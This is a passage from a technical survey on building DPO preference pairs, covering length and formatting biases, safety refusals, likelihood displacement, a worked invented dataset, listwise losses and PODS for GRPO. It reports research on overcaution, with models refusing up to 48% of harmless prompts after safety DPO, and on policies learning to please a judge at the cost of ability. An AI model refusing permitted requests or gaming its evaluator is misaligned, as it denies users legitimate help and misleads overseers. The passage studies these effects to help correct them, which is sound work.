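The starting rate matches the one for Llama-2-7B. With 100 requests, all three changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, and none brought the rate close to the 10% that the same model reached with the best and worst of its own responses.

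The controls don't rule out harm from length, format or relevance. Wang and colleagues didn't remove all three at once, so if each was enough to tell the sources apart, the policy could still have used the other two when one was removed. Matching the average lengths can also still leave length differences within pairs. The policy could equally have used another cue, such as vocabulary or sentence structure.

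Preference pairs may teach a model to rely on stock refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues report two attack success rates. One is based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the other counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Comparing the two shows whether the safe models relied on those phrases.

| Model | Source of the best and worst responses | No listed refusal phrase | Judged fully harmful | Average harm score |
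|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Policy's own | 66% | 10% | 1.88 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Policy's own | 68% | 3% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Six similar models | 89% | 3% | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Eleven models | 12% | 5% | 1.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | Eleven models | 42% | 25% | 2.53 |

Many safe responses contained no listed phrase. Part of the gap between the two rates comes from responses that scored 2 to 4, which were somewhat harmful but didn't count as successes. Those responses can't explain the gap in the third row, where an average of 1.15 means that at least 94 of the 100 responses scored 1, so at least 83 scored 1 without using a listed phrase.

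For all six models, training on the pool of eleven models gave the lowest or joint lowest rate when measured by the phrase list, but never the lowest when judged by GPT-4o. The policies that used stock refusals most were therefore not the safest.

The safe models may still have relied on a stock phrase that wasn't on the list. In one example, Llama-2-7B trained on its own responses refuses a request with "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform", a reply that would fit almost any request.

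On average, the policies trained on GPT-4o's responses used a listed refusal phrase in only 23% of their own responses. If GPT-4o mostly refused the harmful prompts, the policies had learned to rank its refusals above their own responses without learning to write them. DPO allows this because its loss depends on how much a response's probability changes rather than on the probability itself. Suppose a 50-token refusal starts at a log-probability of −100. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising it to −70 increases the implicit reward by 3, enough to remove most of the training signal, but the chance of sampling that exact refusal is still about $e^{-70}$. Cho and colleagues showed that lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss just as well.

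### Refusals in the model's own words

The starting probability of a refusal also matters in a comparison that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They developed Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili, and tested two sources of chosen responses for unsafe requests. People wrote one set of refusals, and the fine-tuned model itself wrote the other when given a system prompt to do so.

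The human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities, while the self-generated ones had neither effect. Li and colleagues attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the fine-tuned model, so training had to pull the model further from what it would normally write. Li and colleagues used self-generated refusals for the released model, but they don't report refusal rates for the comparison.

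Their example suggests that specificity could be another explanation. In it, a user asks for help making a computer virus. The human-written refusal apologises and invites the user to ask something else, which would fit a harmless request equally well. The self-generated refusal explains what a virus can do, notes that spreading one is illegal, and recommends antivirus software and backups. It is both more specific and more probable than the human-written one, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two properties.

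In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues started from the same model and measured the gradient that different answers to harmful prompts produce in its output layer. At the same learning rate, a larger gradient changes the layer more. The gradient's length was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation, and 7.3 for responses written for each prompt. The lack of an explanation therefore accounted for part of the difference between fixed refusals and responses written for each prompt, but a fixed refusal with an explanation still produced a much larger gradient than those responses.

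They also tested a variant of best-versus-worst pairing on three chat models. For each prompt, the policy generated 50 candidates, which a reward model scored for helpfulness and a cost model scored for harm. The chosen response combined low harm with high helpfulness, a criterion that disfavors short, generic refusals. The rejected response was normally the most harmful one. As a baseline, they trained on the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench responses that were harmful (scored 3 or more out of 5), right after DPO and again after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

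| Model | Original pairs, after DPO | Selected pairs, after DPO | Original pairs, after further fine-tuning | Selected pairs, after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

The selected pairs made two of the models safer, and the third was already almost perfectly safe on this test. For Alpaca-7B, the improvement probably has little to do with the source of the responses, because an Alpaca-7B model had also written the original pairs. But fine-tuning on harmless data undid most of the safety training in Mistral and much of it in Vicuna, and better pairs recovered only two to four points.

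### When both responses are refusals

On-policy pairs avoid a gap between sources, but a model that already refuses most harmful requests will often refuse in both sampled responses, so the pair doesn't contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this case with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, and always preferred refusals to non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, they used the ranking model PairRM to choose the preferred one.

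In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO on these data reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. The rates fell even though the only goal of training was to make the models refuse, and every pair with one refusal and one harmful answer favoured the refusal.

The cause was likelihood displacement, in which both responses in a pair lose probability. Razin and colleagues show the effect with one-word answers. When a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" can become much more likely, because the training signal is the difference between two words that both express disagreement. Similarly, when both responses in a pair are refusals, some of the probability they lose can go to harmful answers.

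To find the pairs that cause the most displacement, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the sums, over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response, of the vectors from which the model predicts each token. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = h_w \cdot h_l - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the earlier condition for when a training step lowers the chosen response's probability, with these vectors in place of gradients. Pairs with two refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal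 rates less than filtering did.

Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labeled responses from a diverse set of models, and the chosen responses became more probable. This is consistent with *More is Less*, where human-labeled pairs also did fairly well. The poor results in that paper came from datasets in which one source always supplied the chosen response and the policy always supplied the rejected one.

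Sampling more responses would produce more best-versus-worst pairs with a real contrast, but perhaps not many more. If Llama had refused independently 74% of the time, both responses would have been refusals for 55% of the prompts. The actual share was over 70%, which suggests that it refused some prompts almost every time and others rarely. A minimum score gap helps only if the scorer gives different refusals nearly equal scores. Under LLM-jp-4's rule for safety pairs, two refusals that score 5 and 4 would still make a valid pair.

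### Refusing harmless requests

A policy that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *DOG-DPO* (2026) points out that this rate could drop because a model refuses more requests of every kind, and checks for this with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that can look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. Wang and colleagues' tests had no such prompts, so their safest models may also have refused some harmless requests.

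In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest warning about best-versus-worst pairs. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reason about safety policies before it answers. They then sampled several responses per prompt and used a safety classifier, ShieldGemma, to pick the best and the worst. Because the model was already quite safe, the reasoning in the chosen and the rejected responses followed the policies almost equally well.

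Before DPO, the model refused 8% of the safe prompts in XSTest. After DPO on best-versus-worst pairs, its responses to harmful prompts were 100% safe, but it refused up to 48% of the safe prompts. Pairs with rejected responses that clearly broke the policies limited the increase to 19%.

Nearly identical pairs thus led to too many refusals here, but too few in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The choice of scorer may explain the difference. A safety classifier doesn't score helpfulness, so among safe responses it may give its best score to the one that engages least with the request. Pairing the best- and worst-scored responses would then consistently favour caution. Razin and colleagues broke ties with PairRM, which ranks responses by general quality. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two experiments also used different models and training settings.

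Safety training with DPO doesn't always cause over-refusal. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) measured refusals on OR-Bench, a large set of safe prompts, because all its preferred responses shared a refusal phrase that models might overfit to. Refusal rates changed little for most models, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's rate jumped after training on more than 2,000 samples and exceeded 20% with close to 4,000.

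*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that DPO even reduced over-refusal in Hausa. The trained models refused every harmful test prompt and only 11% of the harmless ones. But 94% to 95% of their refusals were of low quality. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful prompts had been of high or medium quality, depending on the training data. Training the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers taught them when to refuse, but their written Hausa became worse.

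Preference data that have nothing to do with safety can also change how often a model refuses. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts in two versions of a model by 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points. The versions differed in the text used at the end of pretraining. Testing only on AdvBench would have missed most of the change, because refusals there fell by only 1.6 and 1.0 points, compared with 15.5 and 11.7 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

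The recipe for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from Nvidia, includes pairs that counter over-refusal. For harmful prompts, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For safe prompts, the chosen response is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal. Refusal phrases therefore appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so a policy has to use the request to predict which response is better. Five open models supply candidates for both, and the developers pick one chosen and one rejected response at random from those that pass the filters. As long as each model supplies similar shares of chosen and rejected responses, the identity of the model that wrote a response is a weaker cue than in a dataset where GPT-4o always writes the chosen one.

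## Building and checking a set of pairs, step by step

The procedure below is for a developer who has a fine-tuned policy, a collection of prompts and enough computing power to sample several responses to each prompt.

1. Sample the responses from the policy itself. Its habits then appear on both sides of every pair, which matters most for safety prompts. A stronger model's responses can teach the policy things it wouldn't write on its own, but each model in the mix should then supply about as many chosen responses as rejected ones.
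2. Draw four or five responses per prompt. A larger pool mainly improves the chosen response and costs proportionally more. The number can also vary by prompt. The method of Wan and colleagues starts with three responses and draws up to 16 if needed, and it tended to need fewer in later rounds of training.
3. Choose a scorer and measure how strongly its scores correlate with length within each prompt. Test it against human judgments on random pairs, because it will look too good on extreme ones. Licences matter too. The developers of LLM-jp-4 ruled out OpenAI's proprietary models, Claude and Llama, because the terms for using their outputs conflicted with an open release or left the position unclear.
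4. Pair the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one. In a pool of dozens or more, reject the lowest of a random five instead.
5. Start with one pair per prompt, and spend any extra budget on new prompts.
6. Filter the pairs by top score, score gap and length, then count what is left from each source of prompts. In the smaller LLM-jp-4 model's data, one maths collection supplied 2,251 pairs with low reasoning effort but only 478 with high effort.
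7. Check the pairs before training and the policy afterwards, as described below.

Five responses may be too few if the scorer only marks answers right or wrong. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that $N$ responses all get the same mark as $p^N + (1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. If $p$ is 90%, five responses would give no pair on 59% of prompts, and 16 responses would give no pair on 19%.

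The evidence on extra pairs per prompt comes from a very small test. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write sonnets and scored how closely its text matched the originals on a 100-point scale. DPO on 65 pairs, one for each of 65 new prompts, raised the score by 0.28 points. Training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no gain. Both differences are tiny, so the result is only a weak reason to prefer new prompts.

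### Filtering the prompts

Filters can also remove whole prompts. To study prompt difficulty, Xiao, Kim and colleagues sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and treated a low average score as a sign that the prompt was hard for the policy. They then trained on best-versus-worst pairs from five responses.

Training Tülu 3 8B, an SFT model, on the hardest quarter of the prompts raised its length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 24.2%. Training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5%, averaged over three random draws. Training on only the easiest 30% gave 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for all the prompts and 33.5% for a random 30%. Improving the chosen responses for the hard prompts didn't help, even when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them.

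A stronger policy may not need this filter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 34.3% when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts and 34.8% when trained on easier ones. The filter may also strengthen a length bias. Tülu's answers were about 40% longer after training on the easier prompts than after training on the hardest quarter. Keeping only the easiest 30% raised its raw win rate by 9.3 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 4.5. A developer should probably set safety prompts aside before filtering, because a scorer may give low scores to every response to a harmful request.

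### Four checks before training

The simplest check is to compute the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. If that share is near 50%, knowing which response is longer is little help in predicting which was chosen, although the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses can still differ.

A second check covers several surface features at once. For each response, a script counts the tokens, bold sections, headings, list items and phrases from a list of stock refusals. The script then puts the two responses in each pair in random order and subtracts one set of counts from the other. The developer trains a logistic regression on 80% of the prompts to predict the chosen response from these differences, and measures its accuracy on the rest. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point.

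Accuracy well above 50% shows that a policy could predict many labels without learning anything about quality, but not that it will. No accuracy threshold separates good data from bad, since a correct refusal of a harmful request also differs from a harmful answer in its surface features, as the findings on separability showed.

The third check repeats both measurements at smaller values of $N$, using the same samples. Five responses contain ten pairs, ten groups of three and five groups of four. Taking the best and worst of each group gives the measurements for $N = 2$, 3 and 4. The results at $N = 2$ reflect the scorer's preferences on random pairs, and any rise from $N = 2$ to $N = 5$ comes from selecting the extremes.

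The last check is to read some rejected responses. A random hundred show what the policy will learn to avoid. Another hundred from the pairs with the widest score gaps are more likely to contain broken text.

### An invented set of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has built 10,000 pairs, each made of the best and worst of five responses to a prompt. Of the prompts, 9,000 are ordinary requests and 1,000 are harmful ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

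If one response in 200 is broken, about 250 pairs will have a broken rejected response, and a random sample of 100 pairs will contain two or three of these. A script that detects repetition and missing endings finds most of the broken responses. The developer replaces each one with the second-lowest response to the same prompt, so the set keeps all its pairs.

The table sorts the 9,000 ordinary pairs by length and by formatting, meaning the total number of bold sections, headings and list items.

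| Length of the chosen response | More formatting than the rejected one | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times as long | 1,700 | 800 | 200 |
| Longer, by up to 1.5 times | 1,500 | 1,700 | 500 |
| Shorter, by up to 1.5 times | 800 | 900 | 400 |
| Shorter, by over 1.5 times | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The chosen response is longer in 6,400 pairs, or 71%. A classifier that uses both length and formatting picks the longer response unless the lengths are similar and the shorter one has more formatting. It gets 6,700 pairs right, or 74%. Formatting alone would give 66% accuracy, so most of its predictive value overlaps with that of length.

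If scores and surface features are roughly normally distributed, the same pools would give these figures:

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 61% | 66% | 69% | 71% |
| Classifier is right | 62% | 68% | 72% | 74% |

About half of the classifier's advantage over guessing is already present in random pairs, so the developer can't remove that half by selecting less extreme pairs and needs a different scorer or a change to the set of pairs. The next table compares two such changes. The first drops every pair in which one response is over 1.5 times as long as the other. The second keeps equal numbers of each type of pair and its opposite. For instance, the chosen response is much longer and more formatted in 1,700 pairs, but only 200 pairs show the opposite, so the developer keeps 200 of each.

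| Treatment | Pairs left | Chosen response is longer | Classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 71% | 74% |
| Length filter | 5,800 | 64% | 69% |
| Balancing | 4,600 | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 3,600 | 50% | 50% |

The length filter removes more than a third of the pairs but leaves most of the length cue, partly because it also discards 500 of the 2,600 pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. Balancing makes the cue useless to this classifier, but a classifier with exact token counts might still do slightly better than chance, because the length differences within a category can be larger in one direction.

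Balancing discards almost half of the pairs, so ending up with the original number takes nearly twice as many prompts. It takes less work to go back to the five responses for each discarded prompt and look for a pair in which the better-scored response is shorter. Such a pair will usually have a smaller score gap and a less reliable label.

Both treatments also discard useful content. Suppose the developer reads 100 of the 2,700 pairs in which the chosen response is much longer and finds that in 40 of them the extra text contains something the request needed. The length filter would remove about 1,080 pairs of this kind. Because the sample is only 100 pairs, the true number could plausibly be from 800 to 1,350.

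The harmful requests need a separate check because they make up only a tenth of the data. Suppose a stock refusal phrase appears only in the chosen response in 780 of these pairs, only in the rejected one in 30, and in both or neither in 190. Picking the response with the phrase, and guessing at random in the 190 ties, would then find the chosen response 87.5% of the time on average.

The developer can keep these pairs, which provide most of the safety training, and balance them with new ones. Following the recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, the developer adds 750 pairs in which the request is harmless and the rejected response refuses it, here with such a phrase. The phrase then appears in 780 chosen and 780 rejected responses. If each sampled response to a borderline harmless request has an independent 8% chance of being a refusal, about a third of these prompts will produce at least one refusal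 in five samples. The developer would need about 2,200 prompts to get the 750 pairs, or more if the refusals cluster on a few prompts.

### Checks after training

The developer samples the policy's answers to new prompts before and after training to see what it has learned from the pairs, because checking the pairs can't show this. The table gives the most likely interpretation of several results.

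| Change after training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Longer answers, higher raw win rate, flat length-controlled win rate | Most of the gain comes from the judge's liking for length |
| Longer answers, both win rates higher | Part of the gain is probably real, but some of the extra text may be padding |
| More formatting per answer, but not per 100 words | The answers have more formatting because they are longer |
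| More formatting per 100 words | The policy has learned to format more heavily |
| More refusals of harmless requests | The policy refuses too broadly |
| Fewer refusals of harmful requests | Pairs of two refusals may have moved probability to harmful answers |
| Higher win rate, lower benchmark accuracy | The policy has learned to please the judge at the cost of ability |

XSTest includes 250 safe prompts for measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. At a refusal rate of 8%, the standard error is 1.7 points, so a rise to 10% is weak evidence of a real change.

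The developer needs comparison runs to tell whether best-versus-worst pairing caused the change, since none of these results shows that. One run keeps the same prompts and chosen responses but draws each rejected response at random from the other four. If the best-versus-worst policy writes clearly longer answers than the policy from this run, rejecting the worst response contributes to the growth in length. If both write equally long answers, the growth comes from the chosen responses, the scorer or the loss. A further run on random pairs, labeled by the same scorer, would show how much of the growth comes from choosing the best response.

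A second comparison trains a model on the length-matched pairs, such as the 4,600 left after balancing. The baseline is a model trained on 4,600 pairs drawn at random from the original 9,000, because a smaller dataset can shorten answers on its own. If the matched run gives shorter answers and the same length-controlled win rate, the original pairs were making answers longer but no better. If it also does worse on maths problems or other tasks with checkable answers, the discarded pairs were also teaching the model something useful about content. If its answers are just as long, the length imbalance in the labels isn't the main cause of the long answers, and a loss with a length correction is worth trying.

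Each comparison between two pairing rules needs several runs. When Xiao, Kim and colleagues drew easier prompts at random three times, the length-controlled win rates were 28.2%, 29.6% and 30.8%, so a two-point difference between rules could come from the draw of prompts.

Before building a second round of pairs, the developer should test the scorer again, both on the new policy's answers and on failed answers saved from before training. In Cieślak and Łubiński's GSM8K experiment, the format checker seemed to fail after training because the policy now made few format errors, but it still ranked successful answers above badly formatted ones with an AUC of 0.995. They recommend testing such a component on the errors it is meant to catch, and keeping examples of those errors in the data if the developer retrains it. The saved answers can be used for both.

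### Losses that keep the middle or the gap

Some methods use all five responses instead of discarding three. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out that a DPO pair amounts to a target probability of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Such a target can't represent a slight preference or a tie.

The simplest alternative is to train on all ten pairs. A ranking loss instead treats the five responses as a single ordered list. Let $y_1$ be the best response and $y_N$ the worst. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists, gives the probability of the whole order as

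$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{\hat r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{\hat r(y_j)}}$$

The first factor is the probability of picking the best response from all $N$, the second is the probability of picking the next best from the rest, and so on. $Z(x)$ cancels here too, because it is the same for every response. Training now includes comparisons between two good responses, where extra length may no longer help. But the loss still ignores how far apart the scores are.

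To keep the sizes, the developer can turn the scores $s_i$ into a target distribution and train the implicit rewards to match it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \,\log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r(y_j)}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how much each point of score adds to the target implicit reward. The loss is lowest when each implicit reward equals $s_i/\tau$ plus a constant, so every gap has a finite target. With $\tau = 2$, a pair scored 10 and 1 has a target gap of 4.5, and a pair scored 7 and 5 has a target gap of 1. Ordinary DPO would push both pairs apart without limit. A policy that met these targets for every response would be the one the older two-step method aims for when it uses the scorer as its reward model.

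The policy then learns the order and size of the scorer's preferences, along with its biases. On best-versus-worst pairs, the targets also tend to be too large, because part of each score gap is scoring error.

Published comparisons between these losses and DPO that use the same responses, scorer and prompts are hard to find, especially ones that report answer length. A developer who tries one of these losses should therefore also run ordinary DPO on the same pools.

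### Keeping only the extremes in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, also samples a group of responses to each prompt. It gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The middle responses have only a small effect. In a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so the size of the gap between the two rewards has no effect, as in DPO.

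Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, found that dropping the responses with middling rewards speeds up GRPO. Generating many responses in parallel is easy, but updating the model on all of them takes a lot of memory. Their method, PODS, generates $n$ responses and trains only on the subset of $m$ with the largest variance in reward.

Xu and colleagues prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest, because replacing a middle response with one further from the mean never lowers the variance. An algorithm can therefore find the subset by sorting the rewards and trying each split between top and bottom. If rewards are only 0 or 1, taking half from each end is always optimal.

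Suppose six of eight answers are right. In the full group, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73, so the average absolute value is 0.87. If PODS keeps two of each, the advantages become 1 and −1. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer such balanced groups. With two possible rewards, the upper limit on the gradient's size is proportional to the rewards' standard deviation, which is highest when half of the answers are right. A balanced group can still produce a gradient well below that limit.

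In six settings with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, PODS came within 1% of ordinary GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster. In four of them, PODS generated more responses per prompt than GRPO. In the other two, both methods generated 512 responses per prompt, but PODS trained on only 128 of them and was 1.7 times faster. On GSM8K, PODS's selection rule also beat selecting at random, taking only the highest rewards, and spreading the selection evenly across the reward range. Performance held up until $m$ fell to about 4, so the result doesn't support going down to a single pair.

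Answer length stayed fairly stable in most settings, but these tests used maths and chemistry questions whose answers a program can check. Xu and colleagues warn that results may differ for open-ended dialogue. The saving is also limited to the update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that selecting responses after generation doesn't reduce the work of generating them. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) names two related methods, CPPO and DPPO, which also drop responses with small advantages.

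Reward models may also be more accurate at the extremes, which is another argument for using them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, sampled ten programs for each of 164 coding problems and grouped them by reward. They measured how well a group's average reward predicted its share of correct programs. The $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.886 for all programs, 0.922 for the best and a random one, 0.952 for the best and worst, and 0.454 for the best alone.

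Some of this pattern would appear with any reward model. Because a program is either correct or not, the share of correct programs varies most by chance when it is near one half. Keeping both extremes also tends to raise $R^2$, as in the extreme groups approach, while keeping only the best responses narrows the range and lowers $R^2$.

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared these selection rules on two Qwen3 models, using a correctness check for maths and ArmoRM for dialogue. The table shows average accuracy in percent for maths and the average score from a language model judge (0 to 1) for dialogue.

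| Responses used | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (GRPO) | 39.8 | 54.8 | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Largest variance (PODS) | 39.6 | 55.1 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| Best and random | 38.3 | 54.4 | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Best and worst | 38.8 | 53.0 | 0.840 | 0.866 |

On maths, PODS matched ordinary GRPO. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' results, because their main claim is about training time. On dialogue, where a learned reward model supplied the scores, both models did better when the best response was paired with a random one than when it was paired with the worst. The dialogue conditions are the closest to ordinary preference training, although GRPO uses the pairs differently from DPO.

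Zhou and colleagues also flipped 5% of the maths rewards for the smaller model. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the best and worst responses, 2.8 with all of them, 2.3 with PODS and 1.1 with the best and a random one. Choosing the highest and lowest rewards tends to select errors, which may explain the largest drop. If each reward flips independently, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one wrong reward. When such a group's answers are all actually right or all actually wrong, keeping the best and the worst always selects a mislabeled one.
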